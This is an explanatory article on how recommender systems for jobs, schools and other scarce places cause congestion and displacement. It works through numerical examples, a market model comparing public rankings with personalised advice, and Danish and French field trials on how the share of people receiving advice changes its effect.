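# Recommender systems and scarce opportunities: what happens when many people are sent to the same jobs, schools and partners

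## Why the best advice for each person can be bad advice for everyone

A recommender system is software that predicts which of many options a person will like or benefit from, and shows that person the most promising few. Research on these systems grew quickly from the mid-1990s, and online shops and film services soon made them common. Job boards, public employment offices, school authorities and dating services now also use them to help people choose among thousands of vacancies, school programmes or possible partners.

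Any number of people can watch the same film at once, but a vacancy usually goes to one person, and the other applicants have to look elsewhere. Economists call a good rivalrous when one person's use of it prevents or reduces someone else's. A rivalrous opportunity, such as a vacancy or a school seat, is one that becomes unavailable to others when someone gets it. Its capacity is the number of people it can take.

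Congestion occurs when more people pursue an option than it can take, which lowers each person's chance of getting it. In services, it often takes the form of a queue. *Dynamic Service Recommendation with Congestion-Dependent Joining* (2026) explains that recommending a busy service lengthens the wait and makes the service less attractive to later customers, whereas recommending a product to one customer doesn't change its quality or brand for the next. Some engineers apply the word to the recommendations themselves. In *ReCon*, Mashayekhi and Lijffijt (2023) say that a system suffers from congestion when it recommends some items far more often than others, whether or not anybody acts on the advice. They worry about this in job search because it leads to crowding, in which applicants waste effort on jobs they will not get while other vacancies stay open.

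Each person who joins a crowd competing for the same places lowers the others' chances, and seldom has any reason to take that into account. This is an externality, an effect on others that the person choosing does not consider. In a stronger case, called displacement, one person gains a place that somebody else would otherwise have had.

Displacement is hard to detect in an ordinary trial, which compares people who received help with people in the same town who did not. If the helped group takes jobs from the other group, the gap between them widens and the help looks better than it is. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, avoided this problem in France by randomising in two steps. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of eligible young, educated job seekers who would get job placement assistance at either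 none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all, and then randomly chose who would get it. They could then compare unassisted job seekers in markets where many others were assisted with those in markets where nobody was. After eight months, the assisted job seekers were more likely to have found a stable job. But the gain faded, and it appears to have come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no assistance, particularly in weak labour markets. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

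### The rule for a single user

Most recommenders follow some version of one rule:

recommend to person *i* the option *j* with the largest p(i, j) × v(i, j)

Here p(i, j) is the chance that person *i* gets option *j* after trying for it, and v(i, j) is the value of that option to that person. A rule of this kind has a single-user objective, meaning that it picks the option with the highest expected payoff for each user, assuming that everyone else's behaviour stays the same.

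People can almost always get a film that is recommended to them, so only its value to them matters. *Recommendation Technologies*, a survey of the field by Adomavicius and Tuzhilin, defines the recommendation problem in the same way, as choosing the item with the highest utility for each user. Its examples of items are books, movies and restaurants, but the formula doesn't account for the fact that a restaurant can fill up.

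Job recommenders can account for the chance of being hired. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, tested several algorithms with the French public employment service. In their model, the best ranking for job seekers orders vacancies by the product of three things: the chance that the person applies, the chance that an application leads to a hire, and the person's expected gain from a successful application. They compute this ranking separately for each job seeker and deliberately leave out competition, though they note that separate rankings may send several people to the same vacancy and so change the hiring chances. This seems a reasonable simplification for small experiments that compare one algorithm with another, but it is much riskier for a service that advises a whole country.

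Writing the chance as p(i, j) implicitly assumes that it depends only on the person and the option. When an option has limited capacity, the chance also depends on how many other people pursue it, which depends in part on what the system recommends to them. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), who worked on admissions to New York's high schools, call the result recommendation-induced congestion in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*. They class it as a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts.

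This can happen even without a limit on places. *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Su, Bayoumi and Joachims, 2021) models employers with limited attention, who read applications in order of promise and reach the k-th with, say, probability 1/k. An applicant who would suit the employer with probability 0.7 has a 0.7 chance of a reply if nobody else applies. If a stronger candidate applies too, the applicant drops to second in the pile and the chance halves to 0.35. In online retail and streaming, ranking items by their relevance to the user is the best policy under standard assumptions, and the best list for one user doesn't depend on other users. Su and colleagues show that this no longer holds once the other side of the market also has to choose.

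Long before employment offices adopted recommender systems, researchers noticed that the best advice for each person can be bad advice for everyone. Lü, Medo and colleagues (2012), in *Recommender Systems*, called for work on "crowd-avoidance", giving the example of a restaurant that too many users hear about. Gualdi, Medo and Zhang (2013), in *Crowd Avoidance and Diversity in Socio-Economic Systems and Recommendation*, then built a recommendation method that limits how many users share the same item.

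### Ten job seekers and ten jobs

A small example shows how much the assumption can worsen outcomes. Ten people are looking for work, and ten employers have one vacancy each. Each person has a 0.5 chance of being acceptable to the employer at job A and a 0.3 chance at each of the other nine jobs, independently of everyone else. Each person applies for one job, and each employer hires one of its acceptable applicants, choosing at random if there are several. All ten jobs are worth the same to everyone, so the rule depends only on the chance of being acceptable.

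The single-user rule sends all ten people to A, because each has a 0.5 chance of being acceptable there and a 0.3 chance elsewhere. The employer at A fills the job unless all ten applicants are unacceptable, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The expected number of hires is therefore 0.999. Since the ten applicants are in the same position, each has a chance of about 0.1 of being hired, compared with the 0.5 the recommender predicted. The other nine employers get no applicants.

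If one person goes to each job instead, the person at A has a 0.5 chance of being hired and the other nine have a 0.3 chance each, so the expected number of hires is 0.5 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.2. That is more than three times as many hires from the same people and vacancies.

Better data would not fix the single-user rule. The estimate of 0.5 was correct for someone who is A's only applicant. If the recommender lowers its estimate for A to 0.1 after the bad month, every other job will have a higher estimate for the next ten job seekers. If the software breaks the tie the same way for each of them, they will all go to job B, where the expected number of hires is 0.97 and each person's chance is again about 0.1.

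Suppose people had no recommender but knew all the chances and could see where others were applying. They would be in a congestion game, the term that *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) uses for situations where the value of a choice depends on how many others make it. If they start with one person at each job, somebody with a chance of 0.3 will consider joining the one applicant at A. With two applicants, the employer at A hires with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so each has a chance of 0.375. That beats 0.3, and the person moves. A third applicant would lower each person's chance at A to 0.875 / 3, or about 0.29, so nobody else follows. The ten settle with two people at A and eight at jobs of their own, and one job gets no applicant. Expected hires are 0.75 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.15.

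These three totals show two different failures. The gap between 3.2 and 1 comes from a wrong forecast, because ten people acted on a chance of 0.5 that did not exist once all ten had acted on it. The gap between 3.2 and 3.15 comes from an externality, since no one counted how their own choice affected the others. The informed choosers were not mistaken about anything, yet their total was still lower than it could have been.

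In this example, the externality reduces hires by under 2 per cent and the wrong forecast reduces them by almost 70 per cent. These percentages depend on the chance of being hired at each job. If the chance at A rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other jobs stay at 0.3, informed people keep joining A until three are there, each with a chance of 0.333. The expected number of hires is then 3.10, against 3.6 with one person at each job, a loss of about 14 per cent. The better one option is than the rest, the more people find it worthwhile to choose it, even when they correctly forecast how many others will.

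Informed choice is also demanding, because each person has to know where the others are applying. *A Survey of the Matching Function*, by Petrongolo and Pissarides, describes the standard model of what happens when people don't know this, which treats applications as balls dropped at random into urns. If U workers each apply to one of V vacancies, the expected number of matches is V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^U]. Ten workers and ten vacancies give an expected 6.5 matches even if every worker suits every job, because some vacancies attract several applicants and others none. For the ten job seekers above, who suit A half the time and the other jobs three times in ten, the same calculation gives 2.76 expected hires. Random applications therefore lead to fewer hires than informed choice, but to far more than giving all ten people the same good tip.

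### Average chance and marginal contribution

The loss of 0.05 hires under informed choice comes from the difference between the average chance of being hired at A, which is what an applicant there can expect, and an applicant's marginal contribution, which is the number of hires their application adds to the total.

Suppose Ana is the only applicant at A, and Ben can apply either there or for a job with no other applicants. At A, Ben would have a 0.375 chance of being hired, but his application would raise the expected number of hires by only 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75, because it would lower Ana's chance from 0.5 to 0.375. At the other job, his chance would be 0.3, and his application would add the full 0.3 to expected hires because it wouldn't reduce anyone else's chance. Ben is therefore more likely to be hired if he applies at A, but the expected total number of hires is higher if he applies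 for the other job.

| Applicants at A | Chance of each | Expected hires at A | Hires added by the last applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.292 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.234 | 0.938 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

If each applicant is acceptable with probability p, then each of n applicants for a single job has a [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / n chance of getting it, and the nth applicant raises the expected number of hires by p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, this increase shrinks much faster than each applicant's chance. At A, where p = 1/2, the tenth applicant still has about a one in ten chance but adds only about a thousandth of a hire.

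Ben would gain 0.075 by ignoring the plan with 3.2 hires and applying at A. Ana would lose more than he gained, but a counsellor who worked only for Ben would be right to tell him to apply at A. Even with correct forecasts, a public service that advises both has to decide whose interests its recommendations serve.

### What a better objective has to contain

When a place taken by one person is no longer open to others, a recommender should score everyone's recommendations together, by how many places people end up filling and what those places are worth. Su and colleagues use the simplest such score, the expected number of matches in the whole market.

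The best number of applicants for a job depends most obviously on its capacity, but it can exceed the number of places because some applicants will turn out to be unsuitable. If job A had two places instead of one, a third applicant would still add 0.375 hires on average, more than the 0.3 that the same person would add at a job with no other applicants. A fourth would add only 0.25, so the best number of applicants for two places is three.

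The adoption rate, the share of users who act on a recommendation, matters just as much. Suppose only one in five people follows the advice and the rest do not apply anywhere. Recommending a job that nobody else has been sent to then adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 expected hires. If A again has a single place, the fifth recommendation of A adds 0.066 and the sixth adds 0.059, so the best plan recommends A to five people, compared with only one when everybody follows. If all ten people did follow their recommendations, this plan would produce 2.47 expected hires, compared with 3.2 from recommending A to only one person.

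People sometimes follow very few recommendations. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, emailed French job seekers recommendations for particular firms. They estimate that people applied to about 7 per cent of the recommended firms, and that the emails accounted for only one percentage point of this. At such rates even careless advice may do little harm, but the danger grows as more people receive the advice and follow it. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, gave advice to a different share of job seekers in each region, and found that the benefit shrank as the share rose.

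A recommender also needs to account for how each person's application affects everybody else. This effect is why the marginal contribution differs from the average chance. Behaghel and colleagues included it by assuming that a firm's hiring does not rise one for one with the applications it receives, and they chose the recommendations that maximised total expected employment. The effects on people who never use the recommender have to be counted too. In the French placement experiment, the losses fell on eligible job seekers without assistance, so a service that counted only its own users' hires would have counted all the gains but missed the losses.

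## A model market with one seat per option: public rankings against personal advice

The ten job seekers in the example all had the same best option, but people's preferences usually differ more than that. Two students can agree that a school is excellent and still prefer different schools, because one cares about music and the other about the bus ride. In *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025) built a mathematical model to work out how much different kinds of advice are worth when places are scarce.

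The model has n people and n items, such as students and school places, and each person takes one item. The value of item y to person x is

u(x, y) = (1 − ρ) × q(y) + ρ × φ(x, y)

Here q(y) is the item's common quality, the part of its value that is the same for everyone, and φ(x, y) is its personal fit, the part that differs between people. The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. When ρ is 0, everyone ranks the items in the same order, and when it is 1, only fit matters. Quality and fit are independent random draws, so a good school is no more likely than a poor one to suit a particular student.

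People choose one after another in a priority order, and each takes the remaining item that looks best. Centralised admissions work like this when students choose in order of exam scores. Besbes and colleagues compare unlimited supply, where any number of people can take the same item, as on a streaming service, with a supply of one seat per item, where an item is gone once somebody takes it.

They also compare three levels of information. With no information, all items look alike and people effectively choose at random. With quality only, people know the common quality of every item but not how well it fits them. This represents a public ranking, such as a university league table. With full information, people know both, which represents personalised recommendations.

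Welfare is the average utility people can expect from the items they end up with. The value of a ranking is the increase in welfare when people go from having no information to knowing only the items' quality. The value of personal advice is the further increase when they go from knowing only quality to having full information.

### What the two kinds of advice are worth

In the basic version, quality and fit follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_q and σ_φ. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean when n is large. Writing L for √(2 ln n), the results are:

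| | Unlimited room | One seat each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a ranking | (1 − ρ)σ_q × L | 0 |
| Further value of personal advice | [√((1 − ρ)²σ_q² + ρ²σ_φ²) − (1 − ρ)σ_q] × L | ρσ_φ × L |

The zero is exact for a market of any size, while the other three formulas are approximations for large markets.

Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and people have similar tastes, with ρ = 0.2. If every option has unlimited room, a public ranking is worth 0.8L and personal advice adds about 0.025L, so a streaming service could do nearly as well with a bestseller list. If each option has one seat, the ranking is worth nothing and personal advice is worth 0.2L, about eight times what it adds with unlimited room.

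Personal advice can help even when it isn't very accurate. If the estimates of fit contain random errors as large as the variation in fit, the gain from advice when each option has one seat falls by only about 29 per cent. Making a public ranking more accurate adds nothing. Besbes and colleagues therefore suggest that school planners who want better matches should put more effort into helping students find programmes that suit them than into more precise league tables.

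The formulas are a better guide to how the gain changes with ρ than to its size. In a market of 1,000 items, L is about 3.7, but the best of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Besbes and colleagues simulated a market of that size and got results close to their predictions, but they scaled the results by simulated averages of the best draw instead of L.

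### Why a ranking only changes who gets what

With n people and n items that have one seat each, every item goes to exactly one person. The total common quality people receive is therefore the sum of q(y) over all items, no matter who takes which. Besbes and colleagues call this a conservation property.

A ranking can't raise the total fit either. People who know nothing about fit choose items for reasons unrelated to it, so on average they get the mean fit, μ_φ, whether they choose at random or follow the ranking. Average utility is (1 − ρ)μ_q + ρμ_φ in both cases, where μ_q is the mean quality. With a ranking, people who choose first get the best items and those who choose last get the worst, which may matter a great deal to them but doesn't change the average.

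Personal advice leaves total quality unchanged too, so its whole value comes from fit:

value of personal advice = ρ × (average fit of the items people choose − μ_φ)

The size of the gain depends on how well people can do on fit. Suppose m items remain when a student's turn comes. Earlier students chose according to their own fits, which are independent of hers, so her fits with the remaining items are m fresh draws. Her fit with the item she chooses is at most the largest of these draws.

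In a large market, a student can get close to the best fit without giving up much quality. Among thousands of remaining items, she can restrict her search to a small group with the highest quality. If the group contains m^γ items, with γ slightly below 1, its best fit is about √γ times as far above the mean as the best fit among all m. By letting γ approach 1, Besbes and colleagues show that average fit rises by about σ_φ × L, and multiplying this by ρ gives the formula in the table. The last few students have little choice, but they are a tiny share of a large market.

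### Three students and three schools

Dara, Emil and Fay choose a school in that order. North, East and South have one place each, and their common qualities are 6, 5 and 4. With ρ = 0.5, a place is worth the average of its quality and its fit. The fits are:

| | North (quality 6) | East (quality 5) | South (quality 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Emil | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Fay | 9 | 0 | 3 |

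If the students know nothing, they choose at random. They always fill all three schools, so they receive a total quality of 15, and their total fit averages 12 over the six possible assignments.

If they have a ranking, Dara takes North, Emil takes East and Fay is left with South. Total quality is again 15 and total fit is 3 + 6 + 3 = 12. (These numbers make the fit exactly average. With other numbers a ranking could do better or worse by luck, but the luck cancels out over many markets.)

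If they also know their fits, Dara takes East, worth 5.5 to her, instead of North, worth 4.5. Emil would have liked East too, but he takes South, worth 5 to him. That leaves North for Fay, who values it at 7.5. Total quality is still 15, but total fit rises to 21.

| | Average quality | Average fit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat each, no information | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| One seat each, ranking | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
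| One seat each, personal advice | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Unlimited room, no information | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited room, ranking | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Unlimited room, personal advice | 5.33 | 7 | 6.17 |

With unlimited room, all three students can follow the ranking and choose North, so average quality rises to 6 and the ranking is worth 0.5. With one seat per option, the ranking is worth nothing, and personal advice is worth 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 1.5.

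The gain is proportional to ρ only in a large market. If ρ is 0.2 in this example, Dara prefers North even when she knows her fits, Emil takes East and Fay gets South. The ranking produces the same assignment, so personal advice brings no gain. Dara would have to give up a point of quality to get a better fit. With thousands of schools, she could find one of almost the same quality that suited her better.

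### Other payoffs, neighbourhood priorities and prices

Besbes and colleagues also replaced the normal distributions with exponential distributions, distributions with an upper limit, and Pareto distributions, in which a few values are enormous. With one seat per option, a ranking was still worth exactly nothing in every case, and the value of personal advice in a large market was proportional to ρ. How much this value grows with the size of the market depends on how extreme the best fits can be. If fit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the gain never exceeds ρ/2, because nobody can do better than a fit of 1.

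The result for rankings also holds when schools have many seats, provided that the total number of seats equals the number of students. Each school's quality then counts once for every seat, and the total quality is still fixed.

Many cities give local children priority at their neighbourhood schools. To model this, Besbes and colleagues divided students and schools into two groups and had each school admit students from its own group first. The ranking was still worth nothing on average, because students filled every seat. Personal advice kept most of its value. When fit is normally distributed, its guaranteed gain in a large market is the same as without priorities. The guarantee is smaller for Pareto distributions, where very good fits are rare and each student benefits more from a wide choice. With two equally large neighbourhoods and a Pareto exponent of 2, it is about 71 per cent of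 the gain without priorities.

Prices determine who keeps the gain. In this version of the model, sellers set their prices before the buyers arrive, and quality and fit are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The results for a large market with ρ = 0.5 are:

| | Average gain per buyer | Average revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|
| As many buyers as items, no information | 0 | 0.50 |
| As many buyers as items, ranking | 0 | 0.50 |
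| As many buyers as items, personal advice | about 0 | about 0.75 |
| 80 buyers per 100 items, no information | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80 buyers per 100 items, ranking | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 80 buyers per 100 items, personal advice | 0.60 | 0.16 |

When there are at least as many buyers as items, every seller can find a buyer and charges close to what the item is worth. Personal advice leads buyers to items that suit them better, and sellers raise their prices by almost the whole improvement. When items outnumber buyers, sellers can't raise prices this way, because buyers would buy one of the unsold items instead. The gain from personal advice therefore goes to the side of the market with fewer participants.

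A public ranking gets buyers better items, but they pay more and lose 0.15 on average. Without information, the 100 items look identical and their sellers compete for 80 buyers, so the price falls to zero. A ranking makes the best 80 items recognisable, so each of their sellers can charge for the difference in quality between its item and the 81st. Buyers would gain from a ranking only if there were fewer than half as many buyers as items. The figures for personal advice rest on approximate equilibria, meaning sets of prices at which no seller in a large market could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its own price. Other such sets of prices might divide the gain differently.

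### What happens when people can miss out

In the model, people take turns choosing from the items that remain, and every seat is filled. Nobody applies for a place and fails to get it, so the crowding in the example of the ten job seekers can't happen. Besbes and colleagues do describe people wanting the same top items as congestion, but in their model this only leaves people with a worse fit.

Suppose the three students must all apply at the same moment, each to one school. A school with several applicants picks one at random, and anyone not picked gets nothing. With no information, the students fill 2.11 of the three places on average, and their average utility is 3.17. With a ranking, all three apply to North, two of them get nothing, and average utility falls to 1.67. With personal advice, Dara and Emil both apply to East and Fay applies to North, which gives an average of 4.33. The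 ranking now lowers average utility by 1.5, whereas before it had no effect. Personal advice helps more than before because it also spreads people out. Employers can crowd together in the same way. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, note that if every employer interviews the same top-scoring applicant, at most one of them makes a hire.

People rarely follow a ranking so strictly, and a weaker response can have a different effect. Ghosh, Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti (2009), in *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem in Some Uniform Learning Strategy Limits*, simulated 1,000 customers who each evening chose among 1,000 restaurants with one meal apiece. Everyone could have eaten if each customer had been assigned a different restaurant. Customers all agreed on the ranking, and those who weren't served went without dinner. When they chose at random, about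 63 per cent ate. When the chance of choosing a restaurant was proportional to its place in the ranking, so that the best was 1,000 times as likely as the worst, about 58 per cent ate. When everyone avoided the restaurants that had customers the night before, only 46 per cent ate, because they crowded into the remaining ones.

Customers who partly follow the ranking get fewer meals than those who choose at random, but if a meal's value is also proportional to the restaurant's place in the ranking, they get about 11 per cent more total value, because the restaurants they fill are better. *Decongestion by Representation* (2023) shows that filling more places always raises total welfare, whoever gets them, if the gap between the highest and lowest values, divided by the lowest, is at most 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of items. The highest value can be up to 50 per cent above the lowest with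 three items, but only about 0.1 per cent above it with 1,000. In a large market where quality varies, the number of filled places is therefore a poor measure of welfare.

The result that rankings have no value is most convincing for centralised admissions, where students don't lose a place by asking for a popular school first. It is much less convincing for job boards, where people apply without knowing who else has applied. Even in admissions, researchers who studied New York's printed school lists worried that lists of better schools would send more applicants to schools that were already full.

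Rental sites fall somewhere in between. Besbes and colleagues use Airbnb as an example of scarce supply. Its users can see what is still available, but only because the site tracks it. Fradkin (2017), in *The Critical Role of Digital Marketplace Design*, estimated that without Airbnb's availability tracking and search filters, searches leading to an initially successful match would fall by 68 per cent and rejections would rise by 140 per cent.

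Applications also take time, which the model leaves out. *Managing congestion in matching markets*, by Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, models a market where applicants spend effort searching and employers spend effort screening. Some applications go unread, and some employers screen people who have already found a job. A ranking that drew more applications to popular employers could increase this wasted effort even if the same number of people found work.

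Bhattacharya and Makiranta studied a real market in which people do get rejected. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) uses data on 25,325 applicants to the University of Cambridge, who apply through a college and have a lower chance of an offer when more people apply there. They estimated that assigning applicants to colleges at random would make everyone worse off. Nobody's chance of admission would improve, because the lower congestion at a popular college would exactly offset the lower probability of being sent there, and applicants could no longer choose the college they liked. This supports the idea that matching people to places they prefer has value even when the number of places is fixed. But the study estimates the effect of removing choice, not the effect of giving people better advice.

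The ranking result also depends on having no spare seats. If 80 people choose among 100 places whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, random choice gives them an average quality of 0.5, while a ranking leads them to the best 80 places, which average 0.6. The ranking is then worth 0.1 × (1 − ρ) per person before any change in prices. With m people and n places, where m is below n, the value is about (1 − ρ)(1 − m/n)/2, which falls to zero as m approaches n.

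Finally, the model gives everyone the same benefit from an extra unit of quality. Suppose instead that Dara benefits twice as much from a school's quality as Emil and Fay do. Counting only quality, random choice gives the three students a total of 20 on average. A ranking raises this to 21 if Dara chooses first and lowers it to 19 if she chooses last. The value of a ranking therefore also depends on whether the priority order favours the people who benefit most from good schools. Besbes and colleagues list this kind of compatibility between applicants and programmes as something future work should include.

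## Denmark and Sweden: job advice tested at different scales

The results so far come mostly from models, which rely on assumptions about how people compete. Economists in Denmark and Sweden have tested job recommendations on whole populations of real job seekers. They designed both trials to measure how the advice affects competitors as well as recipients.

### Why the share of people with advice matters

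In the French placement trial, an ordinary comparison would have made the help look better than it was, because the help also affected people who didn't get it. Statisticians call this interference between the treated and control groups, and it can also make advice look useless or harmful.

Suppose 100 unemployed cooks in a town apply for 20 restaurant vacancies, and 40 catering assistants apply for 20 vacancies in the town's school kitchens. Employers fill every vacancy by picking an applicant at random. A recommender then advises some of the cooks to apply to the school kitchens instead, and they all do.

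| Cooks with advice | Chance of a job, cooks with advice | Chance, cooks without advice | Chance, catering assistants | Gap between the two groups of cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.20 | 0.50 | – |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 | +0.18 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

Employers hire 40 people in every row, so the advice never adds a job. But an economist who compared cooks with and without advice would find a large gain, no effect or a large loss, depending on how many cooks had received the advice. Each result correctly describes how the two groups fare relative to each other in the same town. An official deciding whether to advise all the cooks needs to compare a town with advice to a town without it.

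Two-stage randomisation, the method of the French placement trial, provides that comparison by drawing lots first among local markets and then among the people in each. If Y₁(t) is the average outcome of people with advice in markets where a share t has it, and Y₀(t) is the average outcome of people without advice in the same markets, the design can estimate several effects:

- the direct effect, Y₁(t) − Y₀(t) when t is close to zero, which is what advice does for one person when hardly anyone else has it;
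- the indirect effect on people without advice, Y₀(t) − Y₀(0);
- the indirect effect on people with advice, Y₁(t) − Y₁(s), where s is a smaller share than t;
- the overall effect on the market, t × Y₁(t) + (1 − t) × Y₀(t) − Y₀(0).

An ordinary trial estimates only Y₁(t) − Y₀(t), at whatever share the researchers happened to choose.

The markets have to be fairly separate, because advice in one town affects job seekers in the next if they apply for the same jobs. Each market also has to include everyone who competes for those jobs. In the example, a study of cooks alone would miss the catering assistants, whose chances fall from 0.50 to 0.29 when 30 cooks get the advice. Comparing markets also gives less precise estimates, because precision depends more on the number of markets than on the number of people. Researchers choose the groups to suit the setting. A trial in New York, for example,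 randomised whole middle schools.

### The Danish dashboard

People who receive unemployment insurance benefits in Denmark must log in to the public job site, jobnet.dk, at least once a week. When they register, they list the occupations they want to work in, choosing from about 1,020. Altmann and colleagues used a panel on each person's start page to give advice based on this list. Their trial covered all 92,098 people who were registered as unemployed and receiving these benefits on a single day in March 2019. The researchers used national registers to track participants' employment and earnings for 12 months.

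The dashboard could show two advice cards. One gave the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations on the person's list, and the other recommended up to three occupations that weren't on the list.

Altmann and colleagues produced the recommendations by counting the moves unemployed Danes had made into new jobs between 2013 and 2016. For each occupation they kept the five most common destinations, leaving out those with too few vacancies or educational requirements job seekers would not meet. At each login, the software picked one occupation at random from the person's list and showed up to three of its five destinations. Everyone who started from the same occupation therefore saw suggestions from the same short list, and the method did not limit how many people got the same suggestion.

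One group saw the recommendations, another saw the vacancy information and a third saw both. The control group saw a video about the site and a link to their own list of occupations. Altmann and colleagues drew lots among Denmark's 98 municipalities to set the size of each group:

| Municipalities | Control group | Each of the three advice groups | Job seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 10,100 |
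| 44 | 40% | 20% | 45,232 |
| 44 | 10% | 30% | 36,766 |

Because many people look for work outside their own municipality, Altmann and colleagues calculated a local treatment intensity for each person, the share of job seekers with any of the three kinds of advice in that person's municipality and the ones bordering it. It ranged from 10 to 91 per cent and averaged 66 per cent. Even the ten municipalities without advice bordered municipalities where job seekers had it, so nobody in the trial lived in a local job market where nobody had advice.

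The advice slightly changed where people applied. Over the first four weeks, recommendations raised the share of applications that went to the suggested occupations from 26.5 to about 27.1 per cent. Vacancy information raised the share that went to occupations already on people's lists from 52.6 to about 53.4 per cent. All three groups applied in occupations where market tightness, the number of vacancies per job seeker, had been 7 to 8 per cent higher at the start of the trial.

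### How the gains disappeared

A comparison of people with and without advice, ignoring where they lived, shows little effect from the advice. None of the three kinds of advice raised the chance of finding a job within a year. People with vacancy information worked 2.2 per cent more hours over the year and earned 1.9 per cent more. Recommendations raised earnings by 2.4 per cent over the first six months, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after twelve. People who saw both cards did no better than the control group.

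The results are very different when the country is split by local treatment intensity. The table shows, in Danish kroner, how much more people who received advice earned over 12 months than controls in the same kind of area. Average earnings were 146,214 kroner, or about €19,600.

| Share of local job seekers with advice | Recommendations | Vacancy information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +12,746 | +12,374 | +11,415 |
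| 50% to 75% | +1,213 | +2,985 | +63 |
| Over 75% | −2,014 | −733 | −867 |

Where half of job seekers or fewer had advice, either card alone raised working hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5 per cent. Where more than 75 per cent had it, none of the three kinds of advice had a positive effect.

The size of the gain is less certain than the finding that it vanished above 75 per cent. The same four economists repeat that finding in an undated summary for IZA World of Labor, but put the gain at "more than 5%". A gain of 9 per cent is also surprisingly large for advice that redirected fewer than one application in a hundred. People may have changed which vacancies they chose within an occupation, which the share of redirected applications wouldn't capture.

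### The arithmetic of a wider roll-out

Altmann and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the relation between earnings and local treatment intensity. With t as the share of local job seekers who have advice, their 2022 estimates for occupational recommendations are:

gain over people without advice in the same area = 18,412 − 26,198 × t

gain of people without advice over those in an area where nobody has it = 7,915 × t

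The gain within an area falls to zero at t = 18,412 / 26,198, or about 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.76 for vacancy information and 0.69 for both cards together.

Adding the two lines compares a person with recommendations to someone in an area where nobody has advice. The result is 18,412 − 18,283 × t, which stays positive until everyone has advice. These are the figures in kroner, rounded to the nearest hundred:

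| Share with advice | Gain from advice within the area | People with advice, against an area without any | People without advice, against an area without any | Average over all job seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15,800 | 16,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 30% | 10,600 | 12,900 | 2,400 | 5,500 |
| 50% | 5,300 | 9,300 | 4,000 | 6,600 |
| 70% | 100 | 5,600 | 5,500 | 5,600 |
| 90% | −5,200 | 2,000 | 7,100 | 2,500 |
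| 100% | – | 100 | – | 100 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that where 70 per cent of job seekers received recommendations, people with and without them both earned about 5,500 kroner more than they would have in an area without advice. An ordinary trial there would show no effect, because it would compare only those two groups. Where everyone received recommendations, the gain is about 100 kroner, less than a thousandth of average earnings.

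The average gain is highest when about half of job seekers have advice. When 50 to 70 per cent have it, a person still gains by getting it, but each extra recipient lowers the total gain. Ben was in the same position when he considered applying for the job that Ana wanted.

The break-even point of 70 per cent is better supported than the comparisons with an area without advice. People with and without advice in the same area face the same local economy, so differences between areas can't explain the gap between them. The figure of 7,915 comes from comparing areas, and its standard error is 4,518, so the true value could be zero or twice as large. Altmann and colleagues checked whether the areas were alike by looking at people unemployed in 2018, before the trial began. Those in the areas that later had the most advice earned somewhat less. The estimated slope was not statistically significant,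 but at −6,709 kroner it was nearly as large as the one for controls.

The table also assumes that everyone with advice sees recommendations, whereas the trial's treatment intensity counted all three kinds of advice. The rows for 10 to 90 per cent are within the range that Altmann and colleagues observed, and the row for 100 per cent extends the line slightly beyond it.

### Why people with advice lost to each other

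In the French placement trial, the losses fell on job seekers who got no help. In Denmark, they fell on other people who got advice, while the control group, if anything, earned slightly more where more people got advice. As with the cooks, people who follow the same advice stop applying for the jobs they would otherwise have chosen and compete with each other for the recommended ones.

Altmann and colleagues looked for this in the applications that people have to register on the site. For each occupation, they divided applications by vacancies. Where hardly anyone else had advice, people with recommendations applied in occupations with about half as many applications per vacancy as those controls applied in. The difference shrank as more people got advice. Once more than about 64 per cent had it, people with recommendations faced more competition than controls in the same area. Their earnings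 advantage disappeared at close to the same share.

These estimates are imprecise and cover only the first four weeks. Over the full year the pattern was weaker and mostly not statistically significant, perhaps because people changed their job search again when they faced more competition.

The explanation fits recommendations better than vacancy information. People who saw the number of vacancies applied more often in the occupations they had already listed, where controls with similar lists were also applying. The extra competition should have hurt the controls, but Altmann and colleagues found no sign that it did. Their data measure competition by occupation, so they can't show whether the two groups chose different vacancies within the same occupation.

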